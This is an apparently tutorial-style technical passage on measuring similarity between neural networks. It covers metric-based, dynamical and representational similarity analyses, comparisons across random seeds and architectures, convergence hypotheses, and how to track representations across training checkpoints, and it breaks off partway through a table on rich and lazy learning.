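Equal diagonal entries don't guarantee that a network preserves all the information either. Another of their networks receives two numbers in succession and reports which is larger. Near the time of the answer, its metric was approximately proportional to

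[[1, −1], [−1, 1]].

The two diagonal entries of G are equal, but raising both numbers by the same amount leaves the state unchanged, so the network has kept their difference and discarded their sum. To see what a network discards, we therefore need the eigenvalues of G, or at least its off-diagonal entries.

### Recalling two angles in order

Pellegrino and Chadwick's memory network, also with 100 units, receives two angles one after the other. After a delay of 0.5 to 3.5 units of time, a go signal cues it to reproduce them in the same order. The possible states at any moment form a closed loop after the first angle arrives and a torus after the second.

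The network could recall the angles by compressing the one it didn't currently need, or by rotating the torus to align the needed angle with the readout. The metric showed compression. The torus formed while the inputs arrived and stayed stable over the delay. During recall, the network compressed the second angle while reproducing the first, and then compressed the first. A network trained on three angles compressed the two it was not recalling. No particular angle was stretched more than the others, as expected in a task without a decision boundary.

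The researchers also report that the needed angle became aligned with the readout, so they conclude that recall combines compression with a change of orientation. They measure alignment by how far the output moves when the angle changes slightly. This distance grows when the representation turns towards the readout, but also when it stretches, so the measure doesn't distinguish turning from stretching. In trials with different delays, the change in the representation followed the go signal, which suggests that the signal triggers it.

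The network can compress an angle's loop until it is very small but can't eliminate it. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that if the network recalls both angles correctly, each pair of angles must have its own state throughout the delay and recall. This is because all trials with the same delay receive the same input after the second angle disappears, and a smooth differential equation never merges two different states in finite time.

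### Conjugate systems with different geometry

DSA and MSA can disagree about such networks even when both work as intended. DSA approximates a test of conjugacy, which is whether relabelling one network's states can turn its dynamics into the other's, and Behrad and colleagues intend fastDSA to do the same. Relabelling the states by a map h with Jacobian H changes the pullback metric from JᵀJ to JᵀHᵀHJ, which MSA detects unless h preserves angles.

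Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate the difference with the Van der Pol oscillator, a system of two variables whose trajectories settle into a repeating cycle. They lift the plane of states onto a bowl-shaped surface, a paraboloid, by adding a third coordinate:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁, x₂, −α²(x₁² + x₂²)),

where α controls how strongly the surface curves. They take this construction from the group behind MARBLE, which Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*, introduced as a way to compare systems through local pieces of their flow.

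The flat and curved oscillators are conjugate, because the first two coordinates evolve exactly as before. For the metric, we can use the oscillator's starting state as the input coordinates, so that J is the identity at the start. The flat system then has the metric I, and the curved one has

HᵀH = [[1 + 4α⁴x₁², 4α⁴x₁x₂], [4α⁴x₁x₂, 1 + 4α⁴x₂²]].

At the point (1, 0) with α = 1, this is diag(5, 1), so the spectral ratio distance is 1 − √(1/5) = 0.55. The distance is 0.76 at (2, 0) and 0 at the centre. A perfect test of conjugacy would give 0 for the whole system, though DSA might not.

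Ignoring the curvature is right for determining which stable states or cycles a network has. A memory network that stores eight items in eight stable states uses the same mechanism however far apart those states lie. Conjugacy preserves the number of attractors, their stability, and which starting states lead to each of them.

Comparing networks up to conjugacy misses the mechanism when the computation happens on the way to an attractor. In the contextual decision network, the important step is that the irrelevant input shrinks. Unless that input vanishes completely, a relabelling could stretch it back to its original size, so the network would be conjugate to one that never compressed it. A relabelling can also hide temporary amplification, although the orthogonal version of DSA detects some of it, as in the example with matrices D and T.

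MSA also misses differences that DSA can find. For example, the two one-unit networks from the previous section, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) and x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t), both pass through p, 2p and 3p when the first receives inputs p, p, p and the second receives p, 1.5p, 2p. This is true for every p, so no geometry computed from p and time can distinguish the networks. MSA's metric describes the response to changes in the chosen input coordinates, while DSA can use any disturbance that appears in the recordings, including the small ones that distinguish these two networks.

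### Recurrent networks and state-space models

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared RSA, DSA and MSA on the two-angle memory task. They trained ordinary recurrent networks and state-space models, which update their state linearly. Their state-space model chained two linear blocks. The second block received the original input and the tanh of the first block's state. The model's initial weights followed HiPPO, a scheme designed to retain a summary of past inputs. Both architectures had a state size of 100 and were trained for 3,000 steps. The angles each appeared for 0.5 units of time, with a gap of 0.5 between them, and the delay again varied from 0.5 to 3.5.

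Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino first used MSA to compare each model's torus at one moment with its torus at other times. The recurrent network's geometry stayed similar throughout the delay, but the state-space model's changed. They suggest that this is because linear dynamics can't hold a memory in a ring or torus attractor. Linear models may instead store it in rotating activity that shears the torus. Since MSA ignores rotation and uniform decay, the state-space model must have stretched its torus more in some directions than others.

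For comparisons between models they used the full metric over both angles and time, a 3 × 3 matrix at each point. MSA grouped models of the same architecture across seeds and separated trained from untrained models. The three measures then gave different accounts of how the trained recurrent network related to the other models:

- **RSA** distinguished the two trained architectures, but it rated the trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models.
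- **DSA** was more sensitive to architecture, but it found untrained recurrent networks most similar to trained state-space models. It used 10 delays, spaced five samples apart, in recordings of 200 samples.
- **MSA** gave similarities that varied with both architecture and training.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino also used Spearman's correlation to compare how the measures ranked the models. The RSA and DSA rankings had a correlation of 0.4, and each had a correlation of 0.8 with the MSA ranking. Two versions of DSA, one based on angles and one on eigenvalues, ranked the models identically.

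These correlations appear to rest on only four groups of models, the trained and untrained versions of each architecture. With four items and no ties, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. A random ranking would reach at least 0.8 one time in six (4 of the 24 possible orders) and at least 0.4 three times in eight. RSA's near tie between trained and untrained state-space models could by itself account for a swap. These correlations are therefore not enough to establish that MSA is generally closer to RSA and DSA than those two are to each other.

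There is also no independent check on which ranking is correct. MSA's ordering matches the intuition that networks should differ more when both architecture and training differ, but two architectures might have similar dynamics before and after training. DSA's result could also partly reflect the shared input, which the method doesn't model.

In memory tasks, the metric over inputs and time is degenerate at some moments. Before the second angle appears, no state depends on that angle, so every network's metric has a zero eigenvalue. A network's metric also has a zero eigenvalue whenever the network's state stops changing. We have to leave out these moments or add a small multiple of a reference metric.

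Very slow movement is also a problem. Imagine two networks that store the angles as

r(t) · (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂),

where r shrinks at a rate of 0.01 in one network and 0.001 in the other. After one unit of time, their states differ in size by less than 1%. But the first network moves ten times as fast relative to its size, so the spectral ratio distance is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 at every moment. At any single moment, without the time coordinate, the distance is 0. A large distance during a delay may therefore reflect a tiny difference in drift, and it helps to report both versions.

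### Which measure to use

The choice depends on the question and on whether we can run the networks or have only recordings. Without time, the MSA score is always 0 for a task with a single input coordinate. Adding time gives such a task a 2 × 2 metric over input and time, so the score can be nonzero.

| Measure | Suitable question | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA or CKA | Which inputs or moments have similar states? | Recordings with matching inputs and times | Different update rules that produce the same states |
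| DSA | Do the networks have similar stable states, cycles and rates of decay? | Recordings over time, with enough variation to show how activity evolves | Compression or stretching of inputs; effects of external input, unless modelled |
| MSA at one moment | Which input differences does each network emphasise at this stage, such as during recall? | Networks or fitted models that we can differentiate, and at least two input coordinates | Speed, and growth or decay that is equal in all directions |
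| MSA over inputs and time | Do the networks transform their inputs in the same way as the trial unfolds? | Differentiable networks or models, and a common time axis | Responses to disturbances outside the chosen inputs; unreliable when activity is nearly still |

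## Comparing networks from different seeds and architectures

A CKA of 0.65 between a convolutional network and a transformer means little unless we also know the CKA between networks that differ only in their random seed.

### Setting up the comparison

The basic design is to train several networks of each architecture on the same data and score every pair for similarity on the same inputs. Five seeds for each of two architectures give 10 pairs within each architecture and 25 between them. The scores within each architecture are the baseline for the scores between them.

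To check whether the gap could be due to chance, we can divide the ten networks into two groups of five in every possible way and recompute the gap each time. There are 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With three seeds per architecture there are only ten ways, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. Reaching the 5% level requires at least four seeds per architecture.

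Networks trained from different seeds may be more similar in one architecture than in another. Suppose two convolutional networks have a CKA of 0.9, two transformers 0.5, and a mixed pair 0.6. Linear CKA is the cosine between two networks' tables of similarities between inputs. If each table combines a part typical of the architecture with a seed-specific part, and the seed-specific parts are unrelated, the mixed pair's CKA can be at most √(0.9 · 0.5) = 0.67. Dividing 0.6 by 0.67 gives 0.89, which estimates the similarity of the two architectures' typical tables. Most of the mixed pair's dissimilarity would then come from the seeds.

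When two networks differ in depth, we have to choose which layers to compare. One option is to match layers by relative depth, so that layer 4 of 8 is paired with layer 8 of 16. Another is to score every layer of one network against every layer of the other, then match each layer of the first network to its highest-scoring layer in the second. Reporting those highest scores directly would bias the result upward, so it is better to choose the matches on half of the inputs and score them on the other half. The result can also depend on whether we record a layer before or after its activation function, because networks from different seeds can agree much more before it than after.

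CKA, RSA, soft matching and the singular-value form of Procrustes distance can all compare layers of different widths. For measures that need equal widths, Williams and colleagues suggest padding the narrower matrix with zeros or reducing both layers to the same number of principal components. They also define a distance for convolutional layers that allows for shifts between the two networks' feature maps. The best shifts were usually close to zero, which suggests that comparing the same positions in both networks loses little.

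### How far the seed alone changes a network

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, varied only the random initial weights of image classifiers. The networks classified about equally well, but the representations in their intermediate and higher layers differed substantially. Mehrer and colleagues attribute the differences to how the networks arrange individual examples of the categories, which the training task only partly determines. A classifier has to separate cats from trucks, but it can do so with many different arrangements of the individual cats and trucks.

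The differences were smaller in early layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* cites a consistency above 0.95 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the third layer of the image classifier AlexNet in Mehrer and colleagues' data.

*Visual perception of liquids* (2020), published the same year, reached a more optimistic conclusion about convergence. It trained one architecture 100 times with different initial weights and orders of training data. All 100 networks matched human judgements about equally well, and their activity was very similar as measured by CKA, with a score just below 1 in the first layer. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't use their scores to judge which networks varied more.

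Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared measures of different strictness on the same networks. They trained pairs of convolutional image classifiers (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19) on ImageNet and repeated this on CIFAR-100. At each layer, they took every channel's activity at the centre of the image, though a random position gave the same trends. They aligned the two networks in each pair by linear regression, by rotation or reflection (Procrustes), or by reordering units, and scored each alignment by the correlation between the aligned activities on images not used for the fit.

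All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Linear regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes, so two seeds of the same architecture differ mostly by a rotation or reflection. In brain scans of four people, however, linear mappings aligned visual areas much better than rotations did. Training raised the networks' average Procrustes score by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half.

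Each architecture contributed one pair of seeds, so the error bars show how much the scores vary over subsets of the images, but not how much they would change with another pair.

The best-matching layers were at similar depths, even across architectures, under both Procrustes and soft matching. Earlier evidence for this correspondence came mainly from more permissive measures.

### Whether single units match across seeds

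Kapoor and colleagues got surprisingly high scores when they reordered one network's units to match another's. A high score doesn't by itself show that units have counterparts in the other network, since many channels in an early layer respond to similar things. Kapoor and colleagues therefore randomly rotated one network's state space and matched units again. A rotation keeps the geometry but mixes the units, so the score should fall if the original units had counterparts.

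| Network trained on ImageNet | Lowest and highest layer score, original units | Lowest and highest layer score, after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.202 and 0.721 | 0.154 and 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 and 0.791 | 0.143 and 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 and 0.746 | 0.181 and 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 and 0.799 | 0.171 and 0.562 |

The score fell at every layer of these networks. Kapoor and colleagues report changes of up to 202% in ResNet18. A positive score can't fall by more than 100%, so the percentages are presumably relative to the rotated score, which would make the original score at that layer about three times the rotated one. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where at least one layer of ResNet50 scored slightly higher after rotation.

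The vision transformers (ViTs) divide an image into patches and collect information about the whole image in a class token. In these networks, by contrast, rotating the class token's activity made no detectable difference to the unit-matching score.

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that ReLU units explain the contrast. ReLU activities are never negative, and the only rotations or reflections that keep every possible non-negative activity pattern non-negative are those that reorder the units. This argument assumes that activity fills the non-negative region of state space. If it occupies only a narrow part, some other rotations would also keep it non-negative.

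Yamins and Nayebi offer another explanation in *Contravariance Theory*. The class token belongs to the transformer's residual stream, a running sum to which each block adds its output. Since no activation function acts on the stream's units one by one, nothing ties information to particular units there. Inside the blocks, activation functions act on single units, and they predict that units there will match across seeds. Repeating the rotation test on those units would check this prediction.

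### Early agreement and unfamiliar images

Kapoor and colleagues also compared pairs of image classifiers after each of the first ten epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Most of the rise in Procrustes scores came in the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. They found the same pattern when they compared each checkpoint with a fully trained network. They concluded that shared inputs and architecture drive the agreement more than the final solution to the task does.

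The timing only partly supports this. One epoch of ImageNet is about 1.3 million images, enough for a network to learn much of the task, and Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when in the first epoch the agreement arose. Stronger support comes from a pair of ResNet50 networks trained without labels using MoCo, a method that learns to recognise different versions of the same image. Their representations also converged mostly within the first epoch, so class labels aren't necessary for early agreement.

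The researchers tested unfamiliar inputs using 17 altered image sets, including sketches, silhouettes, inverted colours and added noise. Early layers agreed about as well on these as on ordinary images, while later layers agreed less. Later layers agreed more on the image sets that the networks classified more accurately. This may be partly because heavily degraded images leave less for either network to represent.

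Comparing two networks on ordinary test images can overstate how similarly they work on other images. Unfamiliar images may be more informative for choosing between models of the brain, because they bring out differences between the networks' later layers.

### Seeds in language models

Kapoor and colleagues compared language models from Pythia, a family with public checkpoints. The models each had 160 million parameters and differed only in their seed. They were compared on sentences from a collection designed for judging similarity of meaning.

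Linear regression and Procrustes again gave nearly identical scores, and unit matching gave lower ones. Unlike in the image classifiers, agreement stayed high across all layers. Layers at similar relative depths matched best, including between the 160-million-parameter model and a shallower one with 70 million parameters.

Across 154 checkpoints, agreement measured with Procrustes peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, roughly 3% of the 300 billion used for training. It then levelled off or fell slightly, although the models kept getting better at predicting the next token. These models are small, and the result may not hold for much larger ones or for other measures of agreement.

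### Which measures separate model families

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics*, asked which measures best distinguish families of networks. They compared 35 vision models, mostly at the layer before the output. They grouped the models into families by architecture and type of training, such as supervised convolutional networks or self-supervised transformers, which learn from images without labels. All the models had learned from the same ImageNet images, so differences in training data could not explain the differences between families.

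They measured separation by

d′ = (average within families − average between families) / √(average of the two variances).

If similarities average 0.8 within families and 0.6 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases, d′ is 0.2/0.05 = 4.

| Measure | Separation of families, d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
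| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the measures that fit a mapping, those with more flexible mappings separated the families less. Wu and colleagues suggest that families differ in their geometry and in what single units respond to, but share more of the information that a linear readout can extract. They acknowledge that the flexible measures might instead score low because of their own limitations. The CCA variants produced noisy tables with no clear clusters, so their low d′ is weak evidence that the families agree.

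Wu and colleagues cite earlier work by Bo and coworkers that seems to conflict with this ranking. In that work, RSA and CKA mainly separated trained from untrained networks and often confused architectures, while soft matching separated the architectures. Wu and colleagues compared only trained models, from families that differed in training method as well as architecture. How well a measure separates families therefore depends on how else the networks in the collection differ.

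They also combined the measures using similarity network fusion, a method from biology. It turns each measure's table into a network of links between models, then repeatedly adjusts each network using the links in the others, giving most weight to each model's five nearest neighbours. The final table, an average of the adjusted networks, reached a d′ of 11.84, but smoothing over neighbours tends to tighten groups that already exist. Applying similar smoothing to a single measure would show how much of the increase comes from combining measures.

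In the fused table, self-supervised ResNets grouped with self-supervised transformers instead of with supervised ResNets, so the training method can matter more than the architecture. ConvNeXt and Swin, which mix ideas from convolutional networks and transformers, grouped with masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared networks with a measure closer to behaviour. Decision variable correlation measures whether two networks favour one category over another to a similar degree on the same images. Pairs within a family had much higher correlations than pairs from different families. However, the models did not appear to converge on a single solution, and they were not significantly more similar to one another than two monkeys were.

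### Networks as paths

The studies above compare one layer at a time. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) describes a whole network as a path from the input images to the correct labels, with each layer as a point along the way. The labels are also a point, because we can write them as an activation matrix with a 1 in the column of the correct class for each image and 0 elsewhere.

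They mainly used the arccosine of CKA as the distance, so the shortest path between two layers is an arc on a high-dimensional sphere. In the earlier example, the square A lies on the arc between the rectangles B and D. A network whose successive layers arranged the four inputs as B, A and D would follow the shortest path exactly.

Debiased CKA doesn't give each layer a point on the sphere, because its formula can't be written as an inner product of two vectors, one from each layer. Lange and colleagues instead centre each table of similarities and keep only the entries below its diagonal. This removes most of the small-sample bias and still places each layer on the sphere.

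They trained ResNets of various widths and depths, along with VGG networks, on CIFAR-10, with five seeds per model. For each step between layers, they calculated its length, its progress towards the labels and its deviation to the side. The results were:

- Trained networks took longer steps than untrained ones, especially when they had few layers.
- Deeper networks took smaller steps on average, with less progress and less deviation per step, although a few of their steps were as long as those of shallow networks.
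- Wider networks deviated less and took more direct paths.
- Paths turned at angles only slightly above 90 degrees, where 180 degrees would be straight. Training made the turns sharper in wide, shallow networks.

Lange and colleagues had expected training to straighten the paths. They suggest that the architecture may rule out more direct paths, that training may fail to find them, or that CKA may be the wrong distance for judging how direct a path is. A short CKA distance doesn't necessarily mean that a simple function maps one layer to the next.

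On a two-dimensional map, networks with different architectures trained on CIFAR-10 followed almost the same path. Networks trained on TinyImageNet, another image dataset, started along that path and then branched off. The map shows only the two main directions of a 20-dimensional approximation, so smaller differences between architectures could be invisible.

Williams and colleagues studied a much larger set of architectures. The 2,000 classifiers in their maps come from NAS-Bench-101, a database of about 423,000 networks. They found a surprising degree of correlation between early and deep representations, possibly because every network in the database repeats the same small module throughout, so changing the module's design affects both early and deep layers.

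### Matching networks through anchor points

Unlike a similarity score, the relative representations introduced by Moschella and colleagues let us use one network's representation in place of another's. They rely on *anchors*, a fixed set of inputs shown to both networks. In each network, we describe a new input by its similarity to every anchor. The resulting lists have the same length and order in both networks, so we can compare them directly.

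Moschella and colleagues used cosine similarity, which changes if one network stretches its state space. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (Yu, Inal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the lengths of shortest paths under a pullback metric. This metric measures how far a decoder's output moves when the layer's activity changes, whereas the metric in the earlier sections measured how far a layer moves when the input changes. If two networks represent inputs differently but their decoders produce the same outputs, the shortest path between two inputs has the same length in both networks.

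Finding shortest paths is slow, so Yu and colleagues approximate them:

1. Draw a straight line in state space from the input's representation to an anchor's.
2. Place evenly spaced points along the line and pass each one through the decoder.
3. Add up the distances between successive outputs.
4. Repeat for every anchor, and use the resulting list to represent the input.

In tests on 100 images from each of two datasets, the approximation ranked pairs of images almost exactly as the shortest paths did. However, a straight line in one network corresponds to a straight line in the other only if a linear transformation and a shift map one state space onto the other. Otherwise, the straight-line lengths in the two networks can differ even when the shortest paths agree.

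The first tests used pairs of autoencoders trained from different initial weights. The *retrieval* task is to find an image's counterpart among the other network's representations of 10,000 images. The score is 1 if the correct image ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, and so on, averaged over images. Yu and colleagues reached nearly perfect scores with few anchors on three image datasets.

They then compared ResNet-50, two ViTs and DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer. These models don't come with decoders for this purpose, so the researchers trained two kinds for each model: one that predicts an image's class and another, called Diet, that tells individual training images apart. In the *stitching* test, they trained a classifier on one model's lists and applied it to another's.

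| Dataset | Retrieval: cosine | Retrieval: class decoder | Retrieval: Diet | Stitching accuracy: cosine | Stitching accuracy: class decoder | Stitching accuracy: Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.387 | 0.907 | 0.955 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.166 | 0.112 | 0.445 | 0.775 | 0.874 | 0.775 |
| ImageNet | 0.221 | 0.412 | 0.566 | 0.549 | 0.501 | 0.479 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.135 | 0.280 | 0.523 | 0.531 | 0.595 | 0.559 |
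| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.068 | 0.025 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.590 | 0.416 |

Diet was best at retrieval on every dataset. The class decoder was worse than cosine similarity when there were few classes, probably because it discards most differences between images of the same class. It was best at stitching on four datasets, but cosine similarity was best on ImageNet.

The stitching averages include each model paired with itself. Recalculating the CUB averages from the individual scores without these pairs lowers them to 0.47 for cosine similarity, 0.54 for the class decoder and 0.50 for Diet, but doesn't change their order.

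Good retrieval doesn't prove that the original models had the same geometry. Yu and colleagues trained the decoders for different models towards the same targets, so the decoders could have created some of the agreement. Training decoders towards unrelated targets would help measure this effect.

### Do networks converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They call this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They suggest that it happens because images and text both reflect the same underlying reality, and models capture more of its structure as they grow and solve more tasks. Their evidence includes similarities between the representations in vision models and language models.

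Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, which can raise their similarity scores even if their representations don't converge. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated the scores against shuffled inputs, the apparent convergence in measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours in vision and language models, but the distances between inputs did not match. This supports a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which models share local relations between inputs but not an overall geometry.

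Yu and colleagues also matched vision models to text. With Diet decoders, retrieval scores rose from between 0.01 and 0.03 to between 0.08 and 0.11. The text encoder came from CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions, so this result is weak evidence about models trained only on text.

*Contravariance* is the related idea that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and the more similar any two networks that solve it should be. Yamins and Nayebi turn this into theorems for networks with ReLU units or softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU.

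For ReLU units, the argument uses the bend in a unit's response where its weighted sum crosses zero. Suppose that, at each of two successive layers, a linear transformation and a shift turn one network's weighted sums into the other's. Such a transformation can't create or remove a bend, so the bends must occur at the same inputs in both networks. Each unit must therefore have a counterpart in the other network, up to scale, provided the inputs reach its bend and the next layer uses its output.

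The guarantee is stronger for harder tasks. Suppose a layer has d units and needs at least m used units to solve the task to a given error. Then at least a fraction m/d of its units have a counterpart. For example, if a layer of 512 units needs at least 384 used units, at least 75% of the 512 have a counterpart.

A second theorem assumes agreement only at the last layer and derives agreement at earlier layers. It requires *minimal* networks, which roughly means that no unit in a layer duplicates what others contribute. The theorem has exceptions, but they make up a vanishing share of all possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training doesn't pick weights uniformly, so it could in principle favour the exceptions.

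For networks that agree only approximately, the share of matched units at an earlier layer is at least

1 − e²P / ((1 − θ)²d),

where e is the error at the last layer, θ is the required accuracy of each match, and P is the product of the squared factors by which errors can grow at each step backwards. Suppose errors can double at each of five steps, so that P = 4⁵ = 1,024. With 512 units and θ = 0.9, the bound is 1 − 200e², which guarantees nothing once e exceeds 0.07. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the growth factors for real networks, so we don't know whether the bound is useful in practice.

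The theorems don't contradict Braun and colleagues' finding that networks with the same outputs can have very different geometry. Linear networks have no bends, and 1,024 ReLU units are probably far more than a network needs to classify handwritten digits. When a layer is much wider than necessary, m/d is small and the guarantee covers few units.

Kapoor and colleagues regard early agreement between seeds as evidence against task-based explanations. In Yamins and Nayebi's theory, fewer units are necessary when the permitted error is larger, so the guarantee of agreement is weaker early in training. Yet most of the agreement was present after one epoch. This doesn't refute the theorems, which give only a lower limit on agreement, but it suggests that something else, plausibly shared inputs and architecture, produces much of it.

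Yamins and Nayebi also argue that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks. Wu and colleagues' results don't fit this easily, since the separation between families trained on ImageNet ranged from 1.02 to 3.95 depending on the measure. This may be because RSA and CKA respond to duplicated or rescaled units, which the theorems don't account for. The networks may also be far from minimal, or self-supervised and supervised training may count as different tasks.

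How much of the agreement the theory can explain therefore depends on what share of their units real networks need. Yamins and Nayebi expect this share to be moderate or high because larger models keep improving. They suggest measuring it by removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

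## Comparing trained with untrained networks and following training

Two networks can have similar representations before training because they share an architecture and receive the same inputs. Comparing untrained networks measures this initial similarity, and comparing checkpoints shows when training changes it.

### What an untrained network already represents

A layer with random weights preserves much of the layout of its inputs. Suppose a layer has n tanh units whose initial weights are independent, with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ. The weighted sums stay near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line, so the Jacobian with respect to the inputs is approximately the weight matrix W. The pullback metric is then approximately WᵀW. Each diagonal entry is a sum of n squared weights and averages nσ², while the off-diagonal entries average zero. For a wide layer this gives

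G ≈ nσ²I.

The layer magnifies all small input changes equally, so any clusters in the inputs also appear in the layer.

Suppose two trained networks have a CKA of 0.8 and two untrained ones have 0.7. Training may account for more than the difference of 0.1, because it may have replaced the original arrangement with a new one that the networks also share. Comparing each trained network with itself before training helps to show how much was replaced. A score near 1 means that most of the arrangement was there from the start, and a low score means that much of it is new.

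The untrained baseline networks should have the same architecture and initial weight distribution as the trained ones, and should include several seeds. The size of the initial weights matters because large weights push tanh units to −1 or 1, and the layer's geometry then depends on the seed. If a network uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using averages collected during training, we have to compute these averages separately for the untrained version.

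Another possible baseline is a trained network with the weights shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the trained values of the weights but destroys their arrangement.

### The checkpoint procedure

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs that the network doesn't train on, and present them in the same order at every checkpoint. Switch off dropout and any other randomness.
2. Save the network at step 0, then at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and later at even intervals.
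3. Compute the similarity between every pair of checkpoints.
4. Take three curves from this table: similarity to the start, to the end, and to the previous checkpoint.
5. Repeat with other seeds, and compare the runs with one another throughout training.
6. Plot the loss and the overall size of the activations alongside the curves.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses such a table for language models. It correlates the activations of a middle layer between all pairs of checkpoints, then uses these correlations together with accuracy to find when the representation shifts.

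Early checkpoints matter because representations can change quickly early in training. Kapoor and colleagues' image classifiers, for example, reached most of their agreement across seeds within one epoch. Few public language models offer checkpoints this early, so *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) relies mainly on the Pythia models. It leaves out another family, BLOOM, because BLOOM's checkpoints probably begin after the transition it studies. It also uses GPT-2 models trained for the study, with ten checkpoints at token counts that double from 500,000 to 256 million and 20 evenly spaced ones up to 10 billion.

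*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 11 Pythia checkpoints from before step 1,000, but its first checkpoint for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model is from step 1,000. We therefore can't tell from the OLMo 2 checkpoints whether an arrangement formed at step 10 or step 900.

Because each unit keeps its index during a training run, we can also measure the distance between the representations at two checkpoints before and after rotating one to best match the other. If the rotation removes most of the distance, the representation has mainly rotated in state space and kept its shape.

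### How the curves can mislead

Suppose a layer has ten perpendicular directions of activity, each with variance 1 and its own pattern over the inputs. Training amplifies the one direction that the task needs and leaves the other nine exactly as they were. Linear CKA then gives these curves:

| Variance of the task direction | CKA with the start | CKA with the end | CKA with the previous checkpoint |
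|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 0.34 | – |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.998 | 0.98 |
| 100 (end) | 0.34 | 1 | 0.998 |

Training leaves nine of the layer's ten directions unchanged, but the similarity between its initial and final representations is low, which could wrongly be taken to mean that most of the layer has changed. Similarity to the final representation also reaches 0.97 when the task direction has only a tenth of its final variance.

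A dominant direction can also hide changes. Suppose two late checkpoints share the task direction, which has a variance of 100, but none of their other nine patterns. Their CKA is 0.999, their Procrustes cosine is 0.917 and their mean canonical correlation is 0.1. When one direction dominates, the curves are worth recomputing without it.

If every response doubles, CKA and MSA detect no change, while the Procrustes distance without rescaling equals the overall size of the original representation. We can't tell from either result whether the shape and size changed together, so we need to plot size separately.

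The similarity between consecutive checkpoints depends on how many training steps separate them. If a series jumps from step 1,000 to 3,000 and then to 13,000, similarity may dip because the second gap is five times as long. Similarity also depends on the learning rate, since a lower rate makes weight updates smaller and consecutive checkpoints more alike, whether or not the network's representations have stabilised. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), which compares checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with its untrained version, notes that the developers lowered the learning rate to zero during one phase.

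Small changes can also add up. A CKA of 0.99 between neighbouring checkpoints corresponds to an angle of 8.1 degrees. Ten such steps in the same direction make 81 degrees, or a CKA of 0.15, but ten steps back and forth could return to the starting point. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) points out that the distance between the first and last checkpoints doesn't determine the path between them. Comparing the sum of the small angles with the direct angle shows how indirect the path is.

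A curve showing each checkpoint's similarity to the final one always ends at 1, because the final checkpoint is compared with itself. This happens even if the representation was still changing quickly when training stopped. Comparing each checkpoint with the final state of a network trained from another seed avoids this guaranteed rise to 1.

Training runs with different seeds may progress at different speeds, which complicates comparing them. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, give the example of two runs that pass through the same states, one twice as fast as the other. If we compare them step by step, they appear to differ although their paths are identical. We can avoid this by matching checkpoints by loss instead of step number.

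### Rich and lazy learning

In *rich learning*, training builds hidden features that suit the task. In *lazy learning*, the hidden layers stay close to their random initial state, and the network solves the task mainly by changing how it combines the random features. Small initial weights tend to produce rich learning, and large initial weights tend to produce lazy learning.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used this contrast to test MSA on their task of classifying points in a disc by angle. A fixed linear map took the points into 100 dimensions and preserved the distances between them. The networks had a hidden layer of 500 tanh units and a linear readout. Initial weights had a scale of 0.1 in the rich networks and 10 in the lazy ones. Training lasted 300 steps, with 16,384 points per step and a learning rate of 0.001.

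If these scales are the standard deviations of single weights, the regimes follow from how far training can move each weight. The optimiser, Adam, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 300 steps can move it by about 0.3. That is three times the typical size of a small initial weight, but 3% of a large one. Large weights also saturate most of the tanh units, which weakens the gradients that reach the hidden layer.

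The researchers mapped the volume and Dirichlet densities over the inputs before and after training, and drew grids of shortest paths under the pullback metric:

| Network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rich | Uniform, with equal stretching everywhere | Stretched along class boundaries, with points concentrated near class centres |
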